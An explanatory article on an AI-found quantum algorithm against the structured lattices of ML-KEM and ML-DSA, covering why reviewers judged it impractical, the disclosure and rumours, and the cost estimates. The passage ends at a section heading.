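# Why cryptographers judged Claude's lattice attack no immediate threat to ML-KEM and ML-DSA

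## Lattice cryptography, the two standards and how an attack's cost is measured

ML-KEM and ML-DSA are cryptographic standards that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued in August 2024 to withstand attack by quantum computers. ML-KEM lets two parties agree on a secret key over a public channel. ML-DSA lets a person or company sign a message so that anyone can check who signed it and that nobody has altered it since. The security of both depends on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by an unreleased version of its model Claude, that solves some of these problems faster than any earlier method when the problems are large enough. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, judged in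 its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that at the sizes in use the new attack would need vastly more computing resources than attacks already known.

### Why NIST looked for replacements

Quantum computers are worse than ordinary ones at most everyday tasks but very good at a few. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, compares them to graphics cards because both are specialised for particular computations. Quantum computers would be good at breaking RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two older families of public-key systems still in common use.

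An RSA public key contains the product of two large primes, and anyone who recovers the primes can read the owner's messages. Elliptic-curve systems rely on a form of the discrete logarithm problem. Adding a point on a curve to itself many times is easy, but working out how many times from the starting point and the result is hard. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could solve both problems quickly, because both can be reduced to finding the period of a repeating pattern.

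Factoring 15 shows how this works on a small number. Dividing successive powers of 2 by 15 leaves the remainders 2, 4, 8, 1, 2, 4, 8, 1, which repeat with a period of four. Raising 2 to half that period gives 4, and the numbers on either side of it, 3 and 5, are the factors of 15. For a number of several hundred digits, the period is far too long for an ordinary computer to find by any published method, but a quantum computer could find it in a manageable number of steps.

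Nobody has publicly shown a machine large enough to do this to a real key, but estimates of the size needed have fallen. In 2026 Cloudflare reported an estimate of about 10,000 qubits (the quantum counterpart of bits) for P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, and noted that Google had brought forward its own deadline for switching to post-quantum cryptography to 2029. Encryption has to change well before such machines arrive, because an adversary can record traffic now and decrypt it later. According to Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline*, this risk dominated the industry's planning for most of the past decade.

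NIST opened a public competition for replacements in 2016 and received 82 candidates. After three rounds of analysis it chose four. According to NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Key-Encapsulation Mechanism Standard* (2024), ML-KEM derives from one of the four, CRYSTALS-Kyber. ML-DSA derives from another, CRYSTALS-Dilithium. NIST's *Announcing Issuance of Federal Information Processing Standards* (2024) also covers a third standard issued at the same time, a signature scheme based on hash functions rather than lattices.

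### Lattices and short vectors

Two arrows drawn from the same point on squared paper can define a two-dimensional lattice. Suppose one goes 3 squares right and 1 up, and the other goes 1 left and 3 up. The lattice consists of every point you can reach from the start by taking whole-number steps along these arrows, forwards or backwards. These points form a tilted square grid. Apart from the start itself, no lattice point is closer to the start than the tips of the two arrows, which are about 3.2 squares away.

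Other pairs of arrows generate the same grid. One is (16, 22) and (9, 13), which are both long and point in almost the same direction. Someone who sees only this pair has to do some work to find a short arrow. Taking three steps along the first and five steps back along the second leads to (3, 1), one of the original two arrows.

If a lattice is described by two long arrows, a simple procedure quickly finds short arrows that describe the same lattice. Nobody knows an efficient procedure that does this for lattices in general when there are several hundred arrows, on ordinary or quantum computers. Lattice cryptography relies on this difficulty to keep the short arrows secret while the long ones are public.

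*Predicting Module-Lattice Reduction*, by Ducas, Engelberts and de Perthuis, describes block lattice reduction, a family of algorithms that is the main tool for attacking such systems. An attacker starts with a collection of long vectors, searches for the shortest vector within a smaller block of dimensions, then moves on to other blocks to improve the whole collection. Bigger blocks yield shorter vectors, but the time needed grows exponentially with block size. At NIST's lowest security level, the relevant block size is around 380 dimensions.

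### Learning with errors

ML-KEM and ML-DSA hide their secrets in equations, and trying to solve those equations leads to a lattice problem. Oded Regev introduced the underlying problem, learning with errors, in 2005. The task is to solve a system of linear equations whose right-hand sides are all slightly wrong.

A toy version has two secret numbers, x = 3 and y = 5. The arithmetic is modulo 17, which means we keep only the remainder after dividing by 17, much as a clock starts again after 12.

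| Left-hand side | Exact value | Published value, with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2x + 7y | 7 | 8 |
| 5x + 3y | 13 | 12 |
| 11x + 4y | 2 | 2 |
| 6x + 9y | 12 | 13 |

With the exact values, school algebra recovers the secret from the first two lines. Multiplying the first line by 5 gives 10x + 35y = 35, which modulo 17 is 10x + y = 1. Doubling the second gives 10x + 6y = 9. Subtracting the first result from the second leaves 5y = 8, so y = 5 (since 5 × 5 = 25, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 17), and then x = 3.

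The same steps on the noisy values give 5y = 1, hence y = 7 and x = 5. That answer fails the third equation, whose left-hand side comes to 15 when the published value is 2. Multiplying the equations also multiplied their errors. An error of 1 in the first became 5, an error of −1 in the second became −2, and the subtraction combined them into an error of 7. Modulo 17, no error can exceed 8 in size, so nearly all the information is lost.

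An attacker can solve a case this small by trying all 289 pairs of numbers. Only x = 3, y = 5 fits all four published values to within 1. ML-KEM-512, the smallest version of ML-KEM, has 512 unknowns modulo 3,329. Each unknown in its secret key lies between −3 and 3, but that still leaves more than 10^400 combinations to try.

The noise does little to hinder the person who holds the secret. NIST explains how the equations can carry a message one bit at a time, as the toy version also shows. A sender who knows only the published values adds the first and third lines to get 13x + 11y = 10. To send a 0, she sends this equation unchanged. To send a 1, she adds 8, about half of 17, to the right-hand side, making it 1. The owner of the secret computes the true value of 13x + 11y, which is 9. If the number received is close to 9, the bit is 0, and if it is about half the clock away, the bit is 1.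 An eavesdropper who doesn't know x and y has no obvious way to tell a 0 from a 1.

Each pair of whole numbers x and y gives four left-hand sides, which are the coordinates of a point in four dimensions. These points, together with all their shifts by multiples of 17, form a lattice. The exact values (7, 13, 2, 12) are a lattice point, and the published values (8, 12, 2, 13) are close to it. Recovering the secret means finding the lattice point nearest to the published values. Attackers can convert this into the problem of finding an unusually short vector, so the difficulty of solving the equations depends largely on how much computation it takes to find short vectors.

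According to NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard* (2024), ML-DSA's security rests on learning with errors and also on a variant of the short integer solution problem. The task in that problem is to find small numbers, not all zero, that make a set of equations come out to zero, which is also a search for short vectors.

### What the module structure adds

In plain learning with errors, every coefficient on the left-hand side is an independent random number. The resulting lattice has no pattern, so cryptographers call it unstructured. Schemes built on such lattices are bulky and slow.

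ML-KEM and ML-DSA use a more compact arrangement called Module-LWE, which divides the array of coefficients into square blocks and fills each block from a single list of numbers. For example, a block of size four can be built from the list 2, 7, 5, 3, which forms the first column. Each later column is the previous one moved down one place, and the number that drops off the bottom returns to the top with its sign changed. The second column is therefore −3, 2, 7, 5, the third is −5, −3, 2, 7, and the fourth is −7, −5, −3, 2. The four numbers in the list determine all sixteen in the block. In both standards the blocks have size 256, so 256 numbers determine 65,536.

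The length of each list is the degree, n, and the number of blocks is the rank, k. Each list represents a polynomial, and the shifting rule amounts to multiplying polynomials and then replacing x^n with −1. Because n is a power of two here, the resulting number system is a power-of-two cyclotomic ring. A lattice with this symmetry is a module lattice, the kind of structured lattice both standards use.

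Designers wanted the structure because, according to NIST, it makes keys and signatures smaller and multiplication faster. In NIST's outline of a signature scheme without blocks, a public key with the dimensions of ML-DSA-44 would contain an array of 1,024 by 256 numbers, about 262,000 in all. With blocks, it contains 1,024 numbers, and further compression reduces the actual key to 1,312 bytes. Multiplication is faster because it uses the number-theoretic transform, a relative of the Fourier transform that avoids computing all 65,536 products of two polynomials' coefficients.

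The worry has always been that the pattern might also help an attacker. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Keegan Ryan (2026) of the security company Trail of Bits explains that practical attacks had until now made essentially no use of it, treating a structured lattice as though it were a generic one of the same size. The security estimates for the standards also treat the lattices as generic. Kyber's designers did raise the possibility of a better attack, as question 8 in the documentation they submitted to NIST.

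Ducas and colleagues took up that question and compared ordinary block reduction with a version adapted to the block structure. For power-of-two cyclotomic rings, the adapted version needed larger blocks to reach the same quality. For other cyclotomic rings it did better, and in one case they predicted that it would reduce the block size by about 20 dimensions at the lowest NIST level. The results were mildly reassuring about the power-of-two rings used in ML-KEM and ML-DSA, though they left open whether the structure could speed up the search inside each block. The researchers were also studying variations on known methods, so their findings could not rule out a different kind of attack.

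### The six parameter sets

A parameter set is a fixed choice of sizes within a standard. Each standard has three.

| Parameter set | Degree (n) | Rank | Modulus (q) | NIST category | Public key, bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM-512 | 256 | 2 | 3,329 | 1 | 800 |
| ML-KEM-768 | 256 | 3 | 3,329 | 3 | 1,184 |
| ML-KEM-1024 | 256 | 4 | 3,329 | 5 | 1,568 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 256 | 4 (4 × 4 blocks) | 8,380,417 | 2 | 1,312 |
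| ML-DSA-65 | 256 | 6 (6 × 5 blocks) | 8,380,417 | 3 | 1,952 |
| ML-DSA-87 | 256 | 8 (8 × 7 blocks) | 8,380,417 | 5 | 2,592 |

The number in an ML-KEM name is the degree times the rank, so 768 is 256 × 3. The two digits in an ML-DSA name are the height and width of the array of blocks, which need not be square.

The degree is 256 in every row. The designers made stronger versions by adding blocks without changing the size of each block, so implementers can use the same polynomial multiplication code for all three levels of a standard. The fixed degree also matters a good deal for the new attack, whose advantage, as CIRG points out, appears as the degree grows.

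### Counting cost in powers of two

Cryptographers measure the cost of an attack by the number of elementary operations it needs, written as a power of two. Adding 1 to the exponent doubles that number, adding 10 multiplies it by about a thousand, and adding 20 multiplies it by about a million. An attack that needs 2^140 operations therefore takes about a million times as many as one that needs 2^120.

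NIST's *Security (Evaluation Criteria)* defines five categories, each tied to a task that cryptographers already understand well. NIST chose these over a single figure of the kind described above, often called "bits of security", because nobody could say which quantum algorithms were still to be discovered or how fast and expensive future quantum computers would be. Three of the tasks are searches for the key of AES, the standard cipher for bulk encryption. The other two are searches for a collision in a hash function, which is a pair of inputs that produce the same short fingerprint.

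| Category | Breaking the scheme must cost at least as much as | Classical gates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | finding a 128-bit AES key | 2^143 |
| 2 | finding a collision in a 256-bit hash | 2^146 |
| 3 | finding a 192-bit AES key | 2^207 |
| 4 | finding a collision in a 384-bit hash | 2^210 |
| 5 | finding a 256-bit AES key | 2^272 |

A gate is a single logical operation on one or two bits. The category 1 figure is larger than 2^128, the number of possible keys, because testing each key takes about 2^15 (roughly 33,000) gates.

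Perlner (2020), writing for NIST's post-quantum team in *Update on category 1 security*, estimated that a computation of size 2^143 would cost about 2^64 dollars, or 18 billion billion, on custom hardware like that used to mine bitcoin. Most of the money would go on energy, roughly as much as solar panels covering the Earth's entire surface could collect in 500 years.

Quantum attacks complicate the comparison. Grover's algorithm, the standard quantum search method, needs only about the square root of the usual number of steps, or roughly 2^64 for a 128-bit key. Those steps have to run one after another, so an attacker who divides the search among many machines to finish sooner loses much of the advantage. NIST therefore suggested capping the number of steps a quantum attack can run in sequence. Finding a 128-bit AES key takes 2^130 quantum gates with a cap of 2^40 steps, about what planned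 quantum computers might manage in a year, and 2^106 gates with a cap of 2^64. NIST added that one quantum gate might cost billions or trillions of times as much as a classical one, though it advised designers of high-security schemes not to count on that difference lasting.

When NIST assigns an ML-KEM parameter set to a security category, it claims that breaking the parameter set takes at least as many resources as breaking the corresponding cipher or hash function, under "any realistic model of computation". The claim is based on estimates of the resources that the best attacks known at the time would need. Nobody has proved that a more efficient attack does not exist, and nobody knows how to prove this for practical public-key systems.

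The word "realistic" is also open to argument. Lattice attacks need enormous amounts of memory, and a plain gate count mostly ignores the work of fetching a bit stored far away. Perlner wrote that NIST might accept an attack of fewer than 2^143 gates as consistent with category 1 if it also needed, for instance, more than 2^100 bits of memory. The cryptographer D. J. Bernstein replied in the same discussion that he found it astonishing that NIST still had no clear and stable definition of its measures four years into the competition. This dispute could decide whether a parameter set keeps its category when an attack is near the threshold, but an attack hundreds of powers of two above the threshold fails under any of the measures they were discussing.

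### Asymptotic and concrete claims

A claim that an attack is fast can be concrete or asymptotic. A concrete claim gives the number of operations needed against one parameter set, such as ML-KEM-512. An asymptotic claim describes how the number of operations grows as the problem gets larger, and it need not give a number for any particular size.

Two invented algorithms, unrelated to any real attack, show how an asymptotically faster algorithm can be much slower at a particular n. The first takes 2^(n/4) steps, which is exponential in n. The second takes n^(10 log n) steps, with the logarithm to base 2. This growth is quasi-polynomial, meaning faster than any fixed power of n but far slower than an exponential. At n = 65,536 the first takes 2^16,384 steps and the second only 2^2,560. At n = 1,024, however, the first takes 2^256 steps and the second 2^1,000. The second becomes faster somewhere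 between n = 4,096 and n = 8,192, so it doesn't help someone whose n is 1,024.

The asymptotic formulas here are complete, but those in real research usually leave out constant factors and smaller terms, which can be large at practical sizes. For example, Ducas and colleagues studied one ring of degree 8 for which their asymptotic formula gives a penalty of 7 extra dimensions for using the block structure. Their detailed prediction, at a block size of 400, is between 11.2 and 12.6. They warn that the formula is too imprecise for estimating the security of actual systems, even though they had implemented and tested the method it describes.

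An asymptotic result can still be important because it may show that a problem is easier than previously thought, and later work may reduce the computation needed at smaller sizes too. But determining what the result means for a key in use today requires a separate calculation that includes all the constants.

### What "broken" means

Cryptographers call a scheme broken when any attack on it takes less computing effort than its designers promised it would, even if nobody could ever carry out the attack. In ordinary speech, people call a code broken only when somebody can read the messages.

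If someone found an attack on ML-KEM-512 that took 2^130 classical gates and little memory, cryptographers would call the parameter set broken, because category 1 requires an attack to take at least 2^143 gates, about 8,000 times as many. But by the NIST team's estimates, the attack would still cost about two quadrillion dollars and use as much energy as a planet covered in solar panels would collect in about three weeks, so everyone's messages would remain private.

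Cryptographers use the word strictly because attacks tend to improve after the first publication and replacing a standard takes years, so they want a warning while there is still time to act. The response can be milder than the word suggests. A public comment on Kyber, headed *ROUND 2 OFFICIAL COMMENT*, quotes NIST's policy during the competition, which was to move a parameter set down to a lower category and keep the scheme if an attack contradicted the claimed category without casting doubt on the maturity of the scheme as a whole.

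## What Anthropic published and who reviewed it

Anthropic sent draft papers on its lattice results to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November 2026, as Otto reported in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (2026), an article for the news site CyberScoop. People who find security flaws often share their findings before publication so that those affected have time to check them and prepare. The papers came out on 30 November, but word that they existed spread much sooner.

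### Two weeks of rumour

Martin (2026) reports in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the rumours included false claims on social media that RSA had been broken. In one version, someone had found a way to factor large numbers in polynomial time, meaning that the steps required grow no faster than a fixed power of the number's length. That would have been an emergency, because attackers might then have recovered RSA private keys with computers they already own. The real result concerned lattices, which RSA does not use, and the attack would require a large quantum computer.

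The rumours reached the general press on Saturday 28 November, when *The Guardian* reported talk of significant cryptographic findings at leading AI companies and noted that no company had confirmed any. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) describes a blog post from the same day by Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. Coinbase said it had seen no specific sign of an immediate practical threat, and that public information did not support the factoring story. It also noted that researchers had lowered their estimates of the quantum resources needed to attack some current systems, and that others, with AI assistance, had found weaknesses in a proposed post-quantum signature design before anyone deployed it.

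Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, had heard about the result and refused to deny it when readers of his blog asked him. Some people on social media accused him of spreading rumours, and one demanded that his university fire him. A few hours before the release, Aaronson posted *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), in which he wrote that he didn't understand why Anthropic had not published as soon as the rumours started, given that nobody was in imminent danger. Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, said that Anthropic had put off publication twice, according to Basis Desk's *Anthropic Delayed Lattice Papers Twice, Justin Drake Says* (2026), an AI-written article on a cryptocurrency news site.

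Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive, learned the main paper's title before the paper came out and posted a cryptographic hash, or short fingerprint, of the title on X. Nobody can feasibly recover the text from a good hash, so Hoskinson could later prove that he had already known the title without revealing it when he posted the hash.

The weakness of this method is that anyone can hash a guess and see whether it matches. Michael DeBono used two AI models, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Fable, to generate plausible titles until one matched. A single wrong letter would have produced a completely different hash, so the match gave him the exact wording. Hoskinson could have prevented this by adding a long string of random characters to the title before hashing it. Aaronson found the episode extremely amusing and explained the title to his readers while the paper was still unpublished.

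On Monday 30 November the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi said he had obtained a copy of the result. He called it "very significant", said it appeared to have come entirely from prompting Claude, and ruled out any connection with RSA. Constantin (2026), in *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’*, also cites a *New Scientist* report from that day in which a US government source called the work theoretical and Yael Tauman Kalai of MIT said it would not threaten the encryption people use today. Anthropic published the papers late that evening.

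### The review group

Kalai belongs to CIRG, which had become public the day before. Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, announced the group on X, which added to the speculation. Weis then wrote that CIRG was independent and "not an Anthropic group", and that nobody should read his post as a hint. Otto noted that the group had not at that point stated on its website how it would choose incidents to review, how it would publish its findings or whether it had any formal authority. A link to a forthcoming statement did not work yet.

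The website named CIRG's 21 members. Fourteen list a US university as their affiliation, and the others work in Singapore, Switzerland, Germany and France, or in industry. Members serve in a personal capacity, so their employers have not endorsed the group's conclusions.

Several members have spent much of their careers on lattices, among them Chris Peikert of the University of Michigan, Daniele Micciancio of the University of California, San Diego, and Phong Nguyen of the French institute Inria. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM Research helped design both Kyber and Dilithium, the schemes that became ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The group also has members from neighbouring fields. Nadia Heninger, also at San Diego, is known for finding flaws in cryptography already in use, and Ryan Williams of MIT studies how much computation is needed to solve problems.

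The panel is well qualified to review the results, but it isn't entirely independent. Anthropic decided who would see the drafts early, and an Anthropic employee introduced the group to the public. Lyubashevsky has an obvious stake in the two schemes, though he also knows them unusually well. CIRG says that Anthropic shared the results with "several of us" on 16 November, so it is unclear how many of the 21 had the full two weeks to study them.

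But outsiders could check the group's main conclusion once the papers were out. Ryan, who is not a member, wrote the next day that the results do not break either standard. He also noted that Anthropic's own paper calls the attack impractical for the parameter sets of ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

### The attack and its running time

Anthropic released four papers, only one of which describes an attack. Its title begins *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* and names two kinds of lattice. The first is integral lattices, in which the dot product of any two points is a whole number. The second is module lattices of small rank over power-of-two cyclotomic rings, which matter here because ML-KEM and ML-DSA both use them.

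The theorem describes how the algorithm's running time grows. CIRG gives the time as n^(poly(k) · log n), where n is the degree, k is the rank and poly(k) is some polynomial in k, such as k² or 10k³. The formula omits factors that grow only polynomially with the input length. If the rank is fixed, so is poly(k), and the time is quasi-polynomial in n.

The running time can be written as 2^(poly(k) · (log n)²), with the logarithm to base 2. If a designer doubles the degree n from 1,024 to 2,048 and leaves the rank k alone, the logarithm goes from 10 to 11, its square goes from 100 to 121, and the exponent rises by 21 per cent. Earlier attacks take time exponential in the dimension of the lattice, so their exponent would roughly double. The theorem shows that, against an attacker with a quantum computer, doubling the degree gains much less than designers could previously expect, at least at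 large enough sizes.

Raising the rank has a different effect because poly(k) is in the exponent. If poly(k) doubles, the running time is squared. This was not obvious from the paper's title alone. Before the release, Aaronson wrote that Ring-LWE (Module-LWE with rank one) and Module-LWE itself could no longer count as hard for quantum computers. After the paper came out, he added that the cost is also exponential in a polynomial in the rank, which he called the most important new information. Tsai (2026) quotes this addition in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*. Aaronson wrote that the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can improve how the cost grows with rank.

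CIRG says the algorithm also covers only "some versions" of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE. According to Ryan, the modulus size, error size and rank strongly affect whether an attack succeeds. He adds FN-DSA, a signature scheme that NIST has numbered FIPS 206, as a third scheme whose strength cryptographers should reassess. FN-DSA uses the same kind of ring, with a degree of 512 or 1,024, but is based on a different problem, called NTRU.

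### What the proof settles and what it leaves to estimation

Along with the papers, Anthropic published versions of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Long proofs often contain small errors that readers miss but a machine check catches. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about using Lean for mathematics, gives a recent example. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 per cent of them with some Lean code. A sign error has since forced the retraction of three, none of which came with Lean code.

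Lean checks a proof against a formal statement of the theorem, which someone has to write. If a theorem in a paper covered every n but its formal statement covered only values above 1,000, Lean would accept a proof of the narrower result. The formal statements therefore also have to be compared with what the papers say in ordinary mathematical language. According to Martin, Anthropic had AI models make this comparison.

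Claude has therefore proved that the algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time when the rank is fixed. This sets an upper limit on the problem's difficulty, since it guarantees that a quantum computer can solve large cases within a certain time. Another algorithm might be faster, so the theorem cannot show that ML-KEM and ML-DSA are safe. It also does not show that they are broken.

The formula also doesn't give the number of operations needed to attack an actual key, which takes a separate calculation. CIRG used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate this number, and arrived at far more than 2^1000 quantum operations for even the smallest parameter sets. This estimate is for the attack as it stood in November. It will fall if someone finds a more efficient version, but the theorem will still be true.

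News reports tended not to separate how the attack's running time grows with problem size from how long it takes at the sizes in use. Otto, for instance, opened his report on the release by saying that the algorithm could in theory crack the mathematics behind the standards faster than any earlier method. Two paragraphs later, he explained that it is far slower than known attacks at the sizes in use. Both statements are accurate, but the first is only about growth, and a reader who stopped there would have come away with the wrong idea.

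### The other three papers and what Anthropic did not find

Martin says that the other three papers support the security of lattice-based systems in general. CIRG says more specifically that they strengthen the theoretical foundation for cryptography based on unstructured lattices, the kind without repeating blocks. Together, the four papers widen the gap in confidence between the two kinds of lattice by raising confidence in unstructured lattices and lowering it in structured ones.

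Anthropic also reported that its search found no better way for ordinary computers to attack any mainstream lattice system, with or without the block structure, and no better quantum attack on the unstructured ones. Martin credits these findings to the review panel, but CIRG's statement attributes them to Anthropic. The panel was passing on the results of a search it had not run itself.

A failed search is weaker evidence than a proof because someone else may find an attack by looking elsewhere. Its strength depends on how hard Claude looked, and CIRG has asked AI companies to publish what they tried and how much effort they spent on each system. But Anthropic's models had just found an attack on structured lattices that specialists had missed for years, so their failure to find one on unstructured lattices is some evidence of security. CIRG considers that failure and the three supporting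 papers, taken together, meaningful evidence that mainstream unstructured systems can withstand quantum computers.

The finding about ordinary computers covers only Anthropic's own work. In a footnote, CIRG mentions some recent attacks on structured lattices that need no quantum computer and take slightly less than exponential time. They use an OpenAI result that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture that a certain basic type of logic problem takes exponential time to solve in the worst case. CIRG describes these attacks as separate from Anthropic's result.

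Anthropic also tested whether its quantum attack could become a real-world threat and concluded that it could not. CIRG was more cautious. It expects researchers to improve the attack soon, and it does not yet know whether the improvements will reduce the computation needed to break the standards.

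## Why reviewers said the standards still hold

An attacker will use whichever attack needs the least computation, so a new attack weakens a scheme only if it needs less than the old ones. The reviewers argued that ML-KEM and ML-DSA still hold because, at the sizes the two standards use, Claude's attack needs far more computation than attacks cryptographers have known about for years, and nobody can carry those out either.

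According to Information Age's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?* (2026), Anthropic itself described the algorithm as "still dramatically slower" than existing methods on keys of realistic length, and said it helps only with keys "much larger than are used in reality". Ilanko (2026), in *AI company finds weakness in future cybersecurity*, quotes Steven Galbraith, a mathematician at the University of Auckland, who thought the result was over-hyped and saw no justification for headlines about "cracked" encryption. Jungco (2026), in *Claude Finds a Theoretical Post-Quantum Attack*, told security teams that the current NIST standards hold.

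Many news reports instead reassured readers that the attack needs a large quantum computer, which nobody has. This is true, but it is a much weaker defence of the standards.

### The missing quantum computer

Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Just Released the Results That Had the Cybersecurity World Sweating Bullets*, called quantum computers "still entirely hypothetical" and thought a useful one was years if not decades away. Recht (2026), in *Cryptopocalypse*, pointed out that people still use RSA 32 years after Shor showed how a quantum computer could break it. He also wrote that engineers have never factored a number larger than 15 on such a machine, and that plenty of people think a real one will never exist.

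Recht's point is a good argument against panic, because nobody can run Claude's attack on a key of any size without a large quantum computer. But NIST issued ML-KEM and ML-DSA mainly because such a computer, running Shor's algorithm, would threaten RSA and elliptic curves. The reassurance would therefore end if somebody built one, just when people most needed the new standards to work.

This offers little reassurance for data that must stay secret for years, because an adversary can record it now and decrypt it later. Martin notes that some of this data could still do damage a decade from now, so a message protected with ML-KEM in 2026 may have to withstand attacks by the computers of 2036.

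Tangermann also reports that Ryan told *The Wall Street Journal* that, without a suitable quantum computer, there is no way to check whether the weaknesses exist. The remark overstates the uncertainty. Nobody can run the attack yet, but Lean has checked the proof of its running time, and that proof is valid whether or not anyone ever builds the machine. Cryptographers can also count the operations the attack needs without running it, as they have done for years with Shor's algorithm.

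Aaronson, an early commenter, wrote that the attack needs a quantum computer. He also wrote that its constants seemed bad enough to make it impractical even on a machine capable of running Shor's algorithm, and that people don't seem to use Module-LWE systems in isolation. ML-KEM now protects about 70 per cent of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare, according to Martin, typically alongside an older algorithm, so an eavesdropper has to break both.

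Pairing ML-KEM with an older algorithm is a sensible precaution against a flaw in ML-KEM that an ordinary computer could exploit. It would not help much against Claude's attack, because anyone with a quantum computer large enough to run the attack could also break the older algorithm with Shor's algorithm. Of Aaronson's reasons, only the amount of computation the attack requires would still protect anyone once large quantum computers exist.

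### What the attack would cost

Attacking ML-KEM-512 or ML-DSA-44 would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, even under assumptions that favour the attacker. CIRG gave that lower limit only to convey the scale and did not publish an estimate of the total number of operations.

When Kyber's designers submitted their scheme to the third round of NIST's competition, they estimated that the best attack then known would take about 2^151 classical gates against the version that became ML-KEM-512. They listed several unsettled questions about how such attacks perform, and thought the true figure could be anywhere from 2^135 to 2^165. The low end is below the 2^143 gates that category 1 requires, so it was debatable whether ML-KEM-512 belonged in that category long before Claude's attack.

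| Quantity | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Minimum cost of an attack under category 1 | 2^143 classical gates |
| Best earlier attack on ML-KEM-512 | 2^151 classical gates |
| Atoms in the Earth | 2^166 |
| Atoms in the observable universe | 2^266 |
| Claude's attack on ML-KEM-512 | far more than 2^1000 quantum operations |

The earlier attack is already infeasible. In Perlner's example, a planet covered in solar panels would take 500 years to power 2^143 gates. It would take well over 100,000 years to power the 2^151 gates the earlier attack needs. Claude's attack needs at least 2^849 times as many operations as the earlier one, a factor with 256 digits.

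The table compares classical gates with quantum operations. Treating them as equal makes the new attack look easier than it is, because a quantum operation takes far more resources than a classical one. But even if it took a trillion times as many, that would add only about 40 to an exponent that is already above 1,000. The reassurance therefore comes almost entirely from the number of operations rather than from their being quantum.

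Someone with a large quantum computer would still do better with the older kind of attack than with Claude's. Kyber's designers published a simplified measure of the older attack that counts only the dominant part of the work. For the smallest version of their scheme, it gives 2^118 operations on an ordinary computer and 2^107 on a quantum one, so a quantum computer helps the older attack a little.

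CIRG considered the attack as applied to both ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and found that it would take vastly too long. Inquisitr's *Anthropic says Claude models found theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026) relays a different explanation from Politico, that Anthropic called its findings theoretical because its models could solve only some of the equations needed to break the standards. That account could be read to mean that the attack doesn't apply to either standard at all.

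CIRG's conclusion would hold even if its estimate of 2^1000 operations were far too high. CIRG called its statement an initial assessment, had help from AI models in making the estimate, and did not publish the calculation with the statement. For most purposes, that would be weak support for a number. Even so, if CIRG had got the exponent wrong by a factor of two and the attack really took 2^500 operations, it would still need 2^349 times as many as the earlier attack. CIRG would have to have overstated the number of operations by a factor of about 2^849 for its judgement to be overturned.

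The judgement also holds under cryptographers' strict definition of "broken", as Martin remarks. An attack that requires more than 2^1000 operations doesn't contradict anything NIST claimed.

A later announcement did not change this assessment. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said these weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. They did not name the affected cryptography, so outsiders cannot yet check these claims.

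### How large a machine

Reporters used comparisons to convey the size of these numbers. Martin wrote that 2^1000 would dwarf the number of atoms in the observable universe even if each of those atoms contained a universe of its own. He was right, since there would then be about 2^532 atoms. Even if each of those contained another universe, the total would be about 2^798, still far short of 2^1000.

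NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) gives the same number with a different unit. Researchers who had read the unpublished paper called the attack completely impractical. According to the article, it would require a quantum computer with at least 2^1000 qubits, which would take many more atoms than the observable universe contains. CIRG's figure was 2^1000 operations. Qubits are components of the machine and operations are steps in the computation. Because one qubit can take part in many operations, an attack can need 2^1000 operations but far fewer qubits. NPR published before the papers came out, and the two units may have been mixed up along the way.

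The conclusion still holds after the correction. If every atom in the observable universe were a processor performing a trillion operations a second, and all of them had been running since the Big Bang, they would have completed about 2^365 operations by now. Even with clever reuse of its parts, a computer made of all that matter would not come close to finishing the computation.

The most widely repeated comparison came from Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at MIT. He told NPR that the attack matters only in a world with "quantum computers larger than the Earth or more", a remark that Inquisitr put near the top of its report. Taken literally, this greatly understates the size of the computer an attacker would need. If only the Earth's atoms had done the work in the previous example, they would have managed about 2^265 operations. Vaikuntanathan presumably wanted an image that a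 radio audience could picture, and "or more" allows for a much larger computer.

He was willing to be named, whereas NPR's first version of the story quoted only unnamed researchers, who asked for anonymity because Anthropic had shared the paper with them but not yet published it. NPR described three of them as independent, but it also reported that many people from the MIT workshop where news of the finding spread had since appeared on the panel's website. Some of the quoted researchers may have contributed to CIRG's opinion themselves, in which case their agreement with it is not separate confirmation.

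CIRG described the scale of the attack as "galactic", a term computer scientists use for an algorithm that beats its rivals in theory but only on inputs too large ever to arise. Galbraith compared it to a recipe that calls for more eggs than all the chickens in the world could produce. A well-known example is David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven's method for multiplying whole numbers. Its running time grows more slowly than that of any other known method, but their analysis applies it only to numbers with more than 2^(1729^12) bits, which are too long for anyone to write down.

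According to Galbraith, Anthropic also used the word "galactic", as the first word of the title of the 283-page attack paper. The title that leaked beforehand did not include it, so Anthropic seems to have added the warning late, perhaps because of the rumours.

Galbraith also said that future developments in quantum computers might make the attacks more practical. Better hardware would bring Shor's algorithm closer to use, but no improvement in hardware can make 2^1000 operations feasible. Claude's attack will become practical only if somebody finds a version that needs far fewer steps.

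### Why the running-time formula gives no cost

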